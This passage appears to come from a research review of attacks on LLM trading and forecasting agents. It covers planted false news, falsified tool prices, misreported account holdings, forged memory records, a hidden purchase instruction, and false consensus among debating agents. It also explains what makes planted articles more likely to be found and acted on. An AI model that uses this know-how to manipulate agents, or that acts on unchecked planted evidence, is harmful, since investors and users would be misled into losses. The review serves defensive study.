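Getting an agent to retrieve a false article is not enough to change its trade. LIFE's articles made up nearly three quarters of what the agent retrieved, but changed its decision on only nine days. Pliny's articles made up about half that share and changed its decision on slightly more days. An article can match the agent's search without giving it a reason to act differently, and the agent also had market prices to consider.

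The ranking of the methods is less certain, since AutoRedTrader beat the next-best method by only three days. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the agent would have changed its decision without any false news. If it varied as much as the model Klement describes, its decision would have changed on about six of the 60 days anyway. Because the agent has memory, a false article that changes one day's trade can also affect later decisions, so 16 changed days aren't necessarily 16 separate successes.

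Unlike an outsider, AutoRedTrader could also edit the agent's prompt to encourage one of five biases, such as overconfidence or an excessive fear of losses. Without these edits, it still changed the agent's decision on 14 days, so most of its success didn't depend on them. Giving the agent a summary of recent price movements and what had followed similar periods in the past reduced the number of days with a changed decision from 16 to 11.

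As in Wang and Saxena's simulation, misleading the agent didn't reliably cost it money. Under three of the four methods, it earned a much higher return than it did without false news.

### Why the success rates are so far apart

Wang and Saxena's 62% success rate and AutoRedTrader's 27% measure different things. Wang and Saxena put each false item directly into the prompt, so the agent always received it. In practice, the agent's software must first retrieve the post. If it retrieved one false post in ten, a 62% success rate would mean about 6% of false posts changed a decision. AutoRedTrader's rate includes the retrieval step, although its false articles arrived every day and made up most of what the agent read.

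The false items differed too. A report of a chief executive's arrest is dramatic and calls for an immediate response. AutoRedTrader's articles had to stay close to real ones, which makes them harder to detect but limits how strongly they can support a different trade. The agents' designs also differed, and some of the agent teams that Wang and Saxena tested were much harder to mislead than their single agent.

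Studies define a successful attack differently. Wang and Saxena count any changed decision as a success, as does AutoRedTrader. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a study of trading teams, counts only changes to the decision the attacker wants, and it excludes days on which the team would have made that decision anyway. Suppose an attacker wants a team to sell, and the team would have sold on 20 of 60 days without the attack. If the attack makes it sell on 12 of the other 40 days, the success rate is 30%. Dividing by all 60 days would give 20%.

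Rizvani and colleagues' 99% is the share of headlines that the model failed to match to a company, and their 3.67 points is a loss of return. Neither figure can be compared with a share of changed decisions.

### Evidence from the models of late 2026

None of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and trading research in general is behind the newest models. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an audit of trading agents published in November, tested models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used GPT-6 Astra only to judge their decisions. The researchers found a problem with evidence, such as a distorted source or an important fact left out, at 67% of the points where agents traded. An agent that misuses genuine news may also handle false news badly, though the researchers planted no false news to test this.

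The closest evidence on newer models comes from shopping. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models bought Christmas presents from lists of ten invented products. One product was a fake bargain, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of the others'. The models bought it in 37% of the trials that included it. Another listing contained a hidden instruction to choose it, and the models did so in only 14 of 6,156 trials.

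False evidence again worked far better than false instructions, this time on much newer models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fake bargain had the best rating and price on the list, while the listing with the hidden instruction had no other advantage.

Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 trials, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it in 16% of trials and GPT-6.1 Sol in 22%. Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company as Opus, bought it in 60%. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian report on the same test, identifies the two Claude models as version 5.5. Each company's top model did better than its cheaper ones. Results from a small model like GPT-4o-mini may well overstate how easily false news would mislead the best current models, but they may still be a fair guide to the cheap models that many people use.

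The user's request also affected how often the models bought the fake, which rose from 19% of trials when the user stated no preference to 53% when the user asked for the best value. A trading agent told to look for bargains might be similarly vulnerable, but choosing from a shopping list differs from trading in a market. The models also couldn't look up the shops elsewhere, and nobody lost any money.

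In 315 trials a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. The models could ask the user a question before buying, but none asked about the suspicious deal.

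## Experiments that alter prices, tools and account records

The experiments with planted news left the agent's prices and account records correct. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted those as well, interfering with one part of a trading agent at a time: its news, data tools, instructions, memory, or view of its own account.

Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index in a replay of October 2025. The experiment compared an adaptive agent, which chooses its tools and when to use them, with a procedural agent, which goes through fixed stages of analysis, decision and order. The paper doesn't name the language model behind either agent.

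| What the researchers changed | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.81% | 0.91% or 0.99% |
| Added real news | 11.59% | Not tested |
| Added false news | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Reversed the instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| Forged past trades in memory | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| Misreported current holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The undisturbed procedural agent has two returns because the paper gives different figures in different places.

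### False news and a cautious agent

Real news increased both the adaptive agent's returns and the size of its bets. Its largest holding averaged 43% of the account, up from 26% without news, and peaked at 80%. With false news, the average was 41% and the peak was 77%, so the agent still made big bets but chose worse ones. Some of this concentration is due to the small account, since a single Microsoft share cost about $520.

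Yan and colleagues conclude that fixed stages partly protected the procedural agent, because its 5.83% return under false news was close to its normal return. But in their other results its normal return was below 1%, so it earned about six times as much with false news as without. Because they didn't test it with real news, there is no way to tell whether the false items helped or hurt. The agent also kept nearly three quarters of its money in cash, so no news could have affected the account much.

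### False prices from a trusted tool

The paper describes a single case of false tool output, which involved the adaptive agent. A compromised server supplied the agent with false prices and social media posts that matched them. On October 22, Microsoft appeared to have fallen to $200 and Apple to $100, both down about 60%. The agent treated the drop as a chance to buy cheaply and spent $1,900 of its $2,639 in cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the prices were back at about $520 and $258. The agent sold everything and, by its own count, had $5,668.

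Nobody could have made this profit in a real market. At the second day's prices, the same shares would have cost about $4,930, nearly twice the agent's cash, so a real broker would have rejected the orders or filled only part of them. An agent that received false prices but traded through a broker that charged real prices would pay the full price for shares that appeared discounted.

On the third day the agent wrote that it still owned the nine Apple shares and did nothing. Yan and colleagues blame the rapid price changes for this confusion. However, according to their log, that day's input indicated that the agent had kept some of its holdings, so the input may have misled it. They also don't show how often the agent makes this mistake when its prices are correct.

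*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests false tool output with a more informative design. Its software runs each tool normally, then alters the result before the agent sees it, leaving the original data untouched. In all 119 tasks where the altered result points to the wrong conclusion, the agent can still find the truth another way. Researchers can therefore see whether it believed the false result, checked it, or recovered the correct one. The *TradeTrap* agent had less chance of catching the error because the social media posts also pointed to a crash.

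### When the agent is wrong about what it owns

In the last test, the tool that reports the account's holdings gave wrong numbers for certain stocks, while a separate record kept the true numbers. The tool always showed the adaptive agent owning none of one stock, so the agent kept buying it. The stock rose, and the agent's return went up from 7.81% to 9.83%.

The procedural agent received the opposite error. It always saw that it owned some shares, so it kept selling. The simulator allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and having to buy them back later, at a loss if the price has risen. The agent's positions grew to an average of about 6.5 times the value of the account. Prices rose, and the account fell from $5,000 to $1,929.

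A false belief about holdings does a different kind of damage from false news, because the agent's trades don't change the reading it is trying to correct. Suppose an agent owns 10 shares, and false good news leads it to want 20. It buys 10 more, sees 20 in its account, and stops. Now suppose there is no false news and an agent with no shares wants 10, but its account tool always shows zero. It buys 10 shares a day, and after five days it owns 50 and still sees none.

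Accurate news and prices won't reveal this error. An agent that has read a false report of an arrest may later see a denial, but it won't find the number of shares it owns in the news. Each purchase also looks sensible on its own, so someone who reviewed the agent's reasoning without checking the broker's records would probably find nothing wrong.

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents resist false news better but are more vulnerable to false account records. Their results don't support the second claim, because the two agents received opposite errors. The adaptive agent's error led it to buy too much, which it could do only until its cash ran out, while the procedural agent's error led it to sell short, which the simulator didn't prevent. If the researchers had swapped the errors, the adaptive agent might have suffered the large loss. A cap on position size, enforced by ordinary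 software outside the model, would have limited the damage to either agent. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, audited the published code of seven academic trading agents and found no such cap in any of them.

The ruined account also had a Sharpe ratio of 1.98, which would normally be a good result. The ratio uses the average daily return, which can be positive even when an account loses most of its money. An account that falls 90% one day and doubles the next has an average daily return of +5% but has lost 80% of its value.

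### Forged memories, and who could plant them

The researchers also added forged trades to the file in which each agent stored its past positions. According to these entries, the agent had sold its holdings and bought other stocks. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent went from a small gain to a small loss. It is unclear whether the forged trades counted towards these returns. If they did, part of the decline came from the stocks the researchers picked rather than from the agents' mistakes.

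*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* points out that the disturbances in *TradeTrap* require access to the agent's tool servers or to the software that reads its account, which someone who can only post news doesn't have. Such a person also lacks the access needed for the test with reversed instructions. Yan and colleagues call this test prompt injection, but they edited the agent's own instructions rather than outside text.

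Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested ElizaOS, which stored conversations from different platforms in one shared memory. A message on the chat service Discord planted a false record, which later led the agent to redirect payments requested on X. In their wider tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, attacks that corrupted the memory succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model, while prompt injection almost never worked on it.

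An agent can also be wrong about its holdings without any attack. If an account page takes a minute to show a completed purchase, an agent that checks too soon may buy the same shares again.

### How much one month can show

*TradeTrap* covers one month in a rising market. The paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so each result apparently comes from a single run. Two sets of results for the undisturbed procedural agent give some indication of the random variation. The returns were nearly the same, but volatility was 9.3% in one and 5.7% in the other.

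Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this variation directly. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the random choices in a run, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Those runs lasted 10 to 12 months, and accounts would normally diverge less in a single month. But the adaptive agent in *TradeTrap* put much more of its money into single stocks, which increases the effect of luck.

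The two-point gain from misreported holdings and much of the gap between real and false news could therefore easily be chance. The 61% loss is unlikely to be chance, because the researchers can trace it to a short position that kept growing. The effect of the reversed instructions is also hard to attribute to chance, since the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47.

The simulation left out trading costs, which most inflates the returns of agents that trade a lot. If each trade had cost $1, the undisturbed adaptive agent would have paid $47 and still gained about 6.9%. The one with reversed instructions would have paid $391 and lost about 6.9%, instead of gaining 0.89%.

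### Agents that barely react to altered prices

*TraderBench* (March 2026) changed only the market data and used the same four conditions for every model. It took historical cryptocurrency prices and produced these versions:

- **Clean:** the original prices.
- **Noisy:** random price errors, typically about 2%, and occasional jumps in volume to three times the normal level.
- **Mixed:** noise combined with altered trends and false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range and then returns.
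- **Adversarial:** coordinated false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines return, Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades, and drawdown. These are the results for the five models that reacted or scored well, with Grok 4.1 Fast as an example of the rest:

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Mixed | Adversarial |
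|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

Seven of the 12 models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, scored between 32 and just over 34 in every condition. One version of the abstract gives the count as eight of 13, but the full results and the *TraderBench* abstract on the conference website support seven of 12. The larger count probably includes a variant of Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised the model's score for finding financial facts by 26 points but its crypto score by only 0.3.

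These seven models' scores probably stayed flat because the models hardly traded, or bought once and held. A false signal can't cause a bad trade if the agent doesn't trade. This is an inference from the scores, since the paper doesn't report how many trades each model made. A small drop under attack is poor evidence of robustness unless the agent was doing something useful before the attack. The procedural agent in *TradeTrap*, which held most of its money in cash, may have looked steady for the same reason.

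Gemma3-27B had the best score on clean prices but lost 28.5 points under noise, which left it about level with the inactive models. It may have been following small price movements that the noise obscured. All five models in the top group scored lowest under ordinary noise. Deliberately false signals lowered Gemma3-27B's score by only 7.5 points, and the other four models scored higher with them than with clean prices.

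The adversarial prices weren't the hardest version, although the researchers had intended each version to be harder than the one before. Signals designed to fool a textbook trading rule may have little effect on an agent that doesn't follow the rule. GPT-4o's gain of six points might mean that it bet against the false signals, as the researchers suggest, but it might also be luck, because there were only six crypto tasks and each model ran once.

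The paper also doesn't specify which prices the simulator used to execute trades. If it used the original prices, the altered ones misinformed the agent. If it executed trades at the altered prices too, a "false" breakout was a real movement within the simulation, and an agent could profit from it. In that case the test measures how agents cope with an unusual market more than whether they can be deceived.

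A model tested on historical prices may also have memorized what happened next. *Profit Mirage* (2025) uses altered prices and news to detect this. If an agent makes the same decision after the evidence has changed, it may be relying on memory instead of the data it was given. Memorization could also explain some of the cases in which agents don't respond to altered prices.

### Does more honest information help?

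*TradeTrap*'s adaptive agent earned more with real news, which suggests that blocking all news to keep out false items would lower its earnings. Larger tests provide weaker evidence of such a loss.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had agents trade 20 large US stocks from March to June 2025 and averaged three runs for each model. Removing news lowered Kimi K2's return from 1.9% to 1.4%, and also removing company fundamentals, such as dividends and market value, lowered it to 0.6%. GPT-OSS-120B lost 1.2% with or without news, and 3.4% without news or fundamentals. The researchers take this as proof that both kinds of information matter, but each model's return typically varied more between runs (by 1.7 points for Kimi K2 and 3.9 for GPT-OSS-120B) than it fell when information was removed.

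*TrustTrade* (2026) found the opposite with GPT-4o-mini. Its analyst agents did best with market data alone, returning 33.1%. Adding fundamentals, news and sentiment lowered the return and increased the drawdown.

Wang's test is the most careful of these. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded in three periods, including the 2020 crash and the falling market of 2022, with three seeds each. Removing all headlines changed the return by an average of −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). Giving each stock another company's headlines changed it by −2.2 points (interval −5.3 to +1.1). Neither result shows a clear benefit from reading the right news, though the intervals are too wide to rule one out. Without headlines, the agents did lose 0.8 points more in their worst five days.

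The agents did take the headlines into account. They gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, and all five models that traded actively in Wang's wider study preferred stocks with good news. Yet good news had almost no relation to a stock's return over the following week. These agents made decisions only once every five trading days, and in the 2026 data Wang found no measurable price movement left to exploit an hour after a headline appeared. An agent this slow can be exposed to false news while earning little or nothing from real news.

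## Experiments that plant false articles before forecasting systems

Some systems read the news to produce a forecast instead of a trade. A forecasting system can give the probability that a company will be insolvent by the end of the year, or it may give a stock's expected gain or loss. People can then bet on the answer in a prediction market, where contracts pay out if an event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark for such systems, and reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

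### From a news search to a probability

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, introduced a design that later researchers have copied. In the version that Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, attacked, the system works in five steps:

1. The model writes several search queries about the question.
2. A search returns articles from before the forecast date.
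3. The model rates how relevant each article is, and the software keeps the best ones.
4. The model summarizes each of these as a list of points.
5. The model makes five forecasts from the summaries, and the system reports the median.

Newer systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search independently, each choosing its next query based on what it has found. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. A formula then moves the forecast away from 50%, because LLMs tend to be too cautious. Alur and colleagues found that better searching led to much better forecasts, so a system that ignored the news to avoid false articles would be less accurate.

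The relevance rating in step 3 measures whether an article is about the question, not whether it is true. An attacker who knows the question can therefore publish a false article about it and wait for the search to find it. They don't need to know the search queries or which model will read the article. Publishing can be as simple as paying a press-release service. In September 2021, a fake release on GlobeNewswire announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, whose price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

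### What one article did, and what five did

Lu and Zhang tested this attack on 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes, using an archive of 17.4 million news articles. They added their false articles to a private copy of the archive, without publishing them, and let the forecasters search that copy.

They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

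The forecasters used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of them used Qwen2.5-7B. The basic version read up to ten articles. The cautious version read at most five and was prompted to rely on how often such events usually happen and to be skeptical of reports with a single source.

One false article per question moved 56% of the basic version's low forecasts above 0.5. With five articles arguing against the original forecast, 69% of the basic version's forecasts and 73% of the cautious version's crossed 0.5. The cautious version's Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.37.

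When Lu and Zhang reran the basic version with no added articles, 12% of these forecasts crossed 0.5 anyway. They also added five balanced articles, which moved 30% of the basic version's low forecasts up and 17% of its high ones down. With this effect subtracted, the five false articles moved 46% of the basic version's forecasts and 50% of the cautious version's. They made no such comparison for a single article, so how much of the 56% is due to the false claim is unknown.

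The balanced articles were also less neutral than they were meant to be. The published example, about the company behind Tether, a digital dollar, describes subpoenas from two regulators and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in the company's reserves. An article like this gives a forecaster good reason to raise the odds of insolvency, so subtracting its effect may make the attack look weaker than it was.

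The forecasters were poor to begin with. Only 15% of the events happened, so answering 0.15 every time would have scored about 0.13, better than any of the three scored with news. The basic version scored 0.25 with news, the same as answering 0.5 every time, and improved to 0.16 without it. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a score of 0.102 for Grok 4.20 in October 2025, though on different questions. Lu and Zhang's results are therefore a weak guide to how the best systems would respond.

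The planted articles also made very strong claims. One reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy, and the basic version's forecast of whether the company would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 0.15 to 0.95. Anyone who believed the report would have given a similar answer, so the forecaster's mistake was believing it.

False articles arguing that an event would happen raised the cautious version's forecasts more than the basic version's, by an average of 0.22 compared with 0.18, after subtracting the effect of balanced articles. Because the false articles were written for the question, they scored 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for real ones. A stricter relevance filter therefore removed mostly real news. The cautious version read at most five articles, of which an average of 3.7 were false.

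### Finding the article and following it

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran a similar attack on newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 183 questions about stocks and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. The false articles about stocks reported an invented event but gave no forecast, and those about prediction-market questions were not allowed to state the outcome.

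An attack succeeds only if the system finds the false article and the article then changes the forecast. Zhang and Stadie measured the second step by placing the article first among the five passages that a forecaster read. They counted a reversal when a forecast that had opposed the attacker's direction switched to the attacker's side.

When forecasters searched once, the false article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had disagreed with it. Without a false article, 17% of stock forecasts and 5% of prediction-market forecasts reversed when the researchers reran them. Reversals on rerunning were more common for stocks because many stock forecasts were close to zero, where a small change could turn a predicted gain into a predicted loss.

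Rates on the stock questions ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. Among the prediction-market questions, politics had the highest rate (88%), followed by economic data (83%) and sports (51%).

The first stage, finding the article, was a much bigger obstacle for forecasters that search once. When Zhang and Stadie added the false article to the archive and let each system search normally, four of the five designs found it in only 2% to 4% of stock runs. The fifth, which also matches keywords and then reranks the results, found it in 15%.

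They also rebuilt two systems that companies use, the AIA Forecaster and an xAI system that averages eight separate Grok forecasts. These found the article in about 90% of runs. The table compares them with the best single-search design. "Reversed" is the share of opposing forecasts that changed sides, whether or not the system found the article.

| Subject | Single search: found | Reversed | AIA Forecaster: found | Reversed | Grok system: found | Reversed |
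|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic data | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

The AIA Forecaster and the single search have the same reversal rate on stocks, but for different reasons. Across all 183 stock questions, the single search found the article 15% of the time. Its opposing forecasts reversed in 76% of cases when it found the article and in 20% when it didn't. The expected total is roughly

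0.15 × 76% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 28%,

and 17 of those 28 points come from runs in which the forecaster never saw the article. Averaging ten agents makes chance reversals rarer, so more of the AIA Forecaster's 33% is probably due to the attack.

The larger systems find the article because they search for the same subject in many ways. One agent may search for a company's earnings and another for its competitors. Zhang and Stadie found that attackers also benefit from variety. Publishing eight versions of one story instead of one raised the chance that the single search would find any of them only from 21% to 28%. Publishing four articles that covered the event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%.

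When an agent in a larger system finds the false article, it reads about 21 other passages alongside it instead of four, which weakened the article's effect for most models. With the article placed in every agent's first search, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts on the Gemini, GPT and GLM models, compared with 80% for a single search. With Grok 4.20 it reversed 96%, so the choice of model mattered more than the design of the system.

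The 90% figure needs some qualification because it counts a run if the article reached any one of the ten agents or any one of the eight Grok forecasts. The researchers also replaced live web search with archives of roughly 3,000 to 4,500 short passages, in which a false article has little competition. Although Stadie co-wrote the AIA Forecaster report, the rebuilt version follows only the published description. That report says the real system searches "high-quality news sources", which may exclude an unknown website, though perhaps not a paid press release.

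However, forecasting systems can still find false articles in a large archive. Lu and Zhang's forecasters found 84% of the false articles planted in an archive of 17.4 million articles. Their search returned the 20 closest matches instead of five, and the false articles were worded more like the question.

### Did the models respond to a falsehood or to news?

A forecast might change just because the system has something new to read. To test this, Zhang and Stadie replaced the false article with a genuine one that the system hadn't already found. For stocks, they counted how often the decision changed between up, down and too small to act on. Genuine articles changed 22% of these decisions, and false ones changed 64%. For prediction-market questions, where the decision is yes or no, genuine articles changed 17% of decisions and false ones changed 52%.

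The researchers attribute the effect to the fabrication, but it would be more accurate to attribute it to a dramatic claim about the exact subject of the forecast. In one case, the Grok system forecast that Disney's shares would gain 1.4% over five days. After it found an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission, it forecast a 2.4% loss. A genuine fine of that size might well have had the same effect, but the genuine articles in the comparison weren't chosen to be as important as the invented ones.

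The models could not reliably separate false articles from genuine ones. Four of them read 195 false passages and 780 genuine ones, one at a time, and judged whether each was fabricated. On average they flagged 98% of the false passages and 46% of the genuine ones, so nearly two thirds of the passages they flagged were genuine. One passage in five was false in this test. If only one in a hundred had been false and the models had flagged passages at the same rates, about 98% of the flagged passages would have been genuine.

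Zhang and Stadie take this to mean that a model can't tell invented news from real news after its training ends. But when they told the models that exactly one of five passages was false, the models picked the false one 94% of the time. The models evidently could tell which passage looked most suspicious, but not how suspicious a passage should look before they rejected it. They may have recognized the writing style of the program that produced the false articles, in which case better-written false articles would be harder to detect.

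The models rarely raised such doubts while forecasting. In the single-search runs, they gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast in 95% of their written explanations and questioned whether it had happened in only 6%. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor did better, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the story had only one source or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaced the agents' average only when the supervisor was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

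A model's written explanation can leave out evidence that influenced its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small forecasting model. The model's explanations left out the influence of fabricated evidence in only 2.9% of cases. But when the researchers removed genuine articles that had strongly affected a forecast, the explanation failed to reflect the change in 23% of cases. This suggests that explanations are fairly good at revealing that a false article was used, but less reliable as a general account of the evidence.

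### Two false articles that contradict each other

An attacker might also want to make a forecast useless rather than push it in a particular direction. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by giving single-search forecasters two false articles, one with good news and one with bad.

With two contradictory false articles, 31% of forecasts were too small to act on, about the same as with one false article and down from 68% with none. A sensible response would be to let the two articles cancel out and forecast little change. The direction also became hard to predict, with forecasts following the first article's direction 44% of the time, down from 86% when it appeared alone.

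In one example, GLM-5.3 Flash expected Texas Instruments to gain 0.6% over five days. It then read invented reports of a government antitrust suit and a large supply deal with Apple. It forecast a gain of 4.0% when the deal was listed first and a loss of 6.5% when the suit was listed first. The order usually mattered much less. Across all the questions, forecasts followed an article about nine percentage points more often when it was listed first.

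The models' explanations mentioned the contradiction in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations included any doubt about the direction.

The test measures only the size of these forecasts, although Zhang and Stadie describe them as confident. The prompt required a single number, prohibited refusals, and offered no way to give a range or a probability. A model that expected a large move but was unsure of its direction could show this only in its written explanation. The results show that the forecast becomes unreliable, but not whether the model would also report high confidence if asked.

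### Why average accuracy hardly changed

Zhang and Stadie checked the single-search forecasters' stock predictions against what prices did. Reading the false articles changed the share with the right direction from 48% to 52%, which is within the margin of error. Splitting the questions by whether the attacker's direction turned out to be right gives a very different picture:

| Attacker's direction | Questions | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with the article |
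|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| Wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| All | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The attacker chose a direction without knowing what the stock would do, so it was right about half the time, as the forecaster had been before the attack. Adopting the attacker's direction therefore left the forecaster's average accuracy about the same. A user who looked only at that average would not notice that the forecasts now depended on what the attacker wanted. Someone trying to sell shares could publish good news and attract buyers without making the forecaster less accurate overall.

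This explanation holds only if the forecaster had little skill before the attack. If it had been right 70% of the time and then followed an attacker who guessed at random, its accuracy would have dropped to 50%. Zhang and Stadie's accuracy figures cover only stocks, where short-term moves are very hard to predict, so they don't show that an attack would go unnoticed on easier questions.

In Lu and Zhang's results, the effect of false articles depended heavily on whether they argued for the more common outcome. Five articles arguing that an event would happen worsened the cautious forecaster's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.432. Five arguing that it wouldn't happen improved the score slightly, to 0.177. The second set was just as false, but 85% of the events didn't happen, so it usually pushed the forecast towards the right answer.

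False articles also reversed short-term stock forecasts more often than longer-term ones. On a separate set of 37 stocks from ForecastBench, a false article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts and 54% of opposing 30-day forecasts. Traders are likely to act on short-term forecasts soonest, which leaves less time for a correction.

### Does the source's name matter?

Lu and Zhang labelled the same false articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites, or the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The average shift in the forecast was 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively. They conclude that the forecaster ignores who published an article. Wang and Saxena's result seems to be the opposite, since their trading agent ignored the false report of an arrest once they removed its source. They suggest that trading agents give weight to attribution, unlike forecasters.

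The experiments differ in too many ways to support that explanation:

| | Lu and Zhang | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The publisher's label | The source named inside the report |
| Amount of false text | Five articles of 350–500 words | One short post |
| What the final model read | Summaries of the articles | The post itself |
| What they measured | Average change in a probability | Whether a trade changed |
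| Size of the test | 500 questions | One stock, five runs per wording |

Lu and Zhang changed the publisher named at the top of an article, such as "Reuters", while the other study changed the supposed sources cited in the text, such as "federal investigators". Lu and Zhang's articles kept their quotes from named officials and their precise figures under every label, so they still looked well sourced.

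The forecasting model may not have received the label, because an earlier step turned each article into a list of points. The prompt for that step had an instruction to include details relevant to the question, but none to include the publisher. If the summaries left the publisher out, the label could not have affected the forecast.

A small change in belief also affects the measurements differently. Suppose an agent cancels a purchase when it thinks a report is at least 50% likely to be true. If removing the source lowers its belief from 55% to 45%, it no longer cancels, while a probability forecast based on the same belief would move only a little. With one stock and nearly identical runs, the attack's success rate can easily fall from 100% to 0%.

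Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, provide evidence that the model itself takes sources into account. They gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, with a source attached to each fact. One of the 13 was Qwen2.5-7B, which two of Lu and Zhang's forecasters use. The models generally preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, so five articles that agree might sway a model even when it can see a label identifying their source as less credible.

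The most likely explanation is therefore that source names can affect both kinds of system, but Lu and Zhang's design hid the label or masked its effect with other information. A direct test would give a forecaster and a trading agent the same single report, keep the publisher visible to both, and separately vary the publisher and the source named in the text.

Showing a forecaster the publisher's name is not enough to protect it from false articles, though. Zhang and Stadie's prompt listed a source beside every passage, but the models still followed most of the false articles, which carried the names of invented news services.

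## Whether teams of agents dampen or spread false signals

Many trading systems divide a decision among several LLM agents. More than one agent then has to accept a false report before it changes a trade, but each agent that repeats the report may make it look better supported.

Suppose a false report that a company's finance chief has resigned reaches a team's news analyst. What happens next depends on the team's structure:

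- In a **chain**, the news analyst summarizes the report for a risk evaluator, which adds its own assessment and passes the result to a trader.
- Under an **aggregator**, the news analyst reports alongside others that study, for example, the company's accounts and its price trend. The aggregator combines their reports into one assessment for the trader.
- In a **debate**, the analysts read and answer one another over several rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

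### One agent against three teams

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena gave false evidence to a single agent and to a team of each type, using eight stocks and five runs per item. Every team ended with the same trader. The table shows how often the planned action changed:

| Planted evidence | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
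| Claim about market opinion | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| False indicator panel | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several invented sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

In every team, the false claim appeared in at least one analyst's output in all runs. In the chain and under the aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary and usually didn't act. According to Wang and Saxena, the debate created a false consensus. Three analysts agreed that the finance chief had resigned, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation, although they all got the claim from the same item.

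False consensus may not be the cause. The debate changed about as many decisions as the single agent did, so the discussion may simply have failed to remove the claim. The trader in the debate also read the full record, while the other traders read a summary, which may have protected them. The best evidence for false consensus is that one-sided selection of evidence succeeded more often against the debate than against the single agent.

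Wang and Saxena first compared each team's decisions with what the single agent would normally do. That comparison could make a team that rarely trades look resistant, so they also compared each team with its own normal decisions. The rates rose to 31% for the chain, 9.5% for the aggregator and 83.5% for the debate, but the ranking did not change. However, the normal decision was to trade in only one of the eight stocks, and the teams never received a true report of similar importance. The aggregator may therefore be just as slow to act on a real resignation.

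### When one analyst reads poisoned posts

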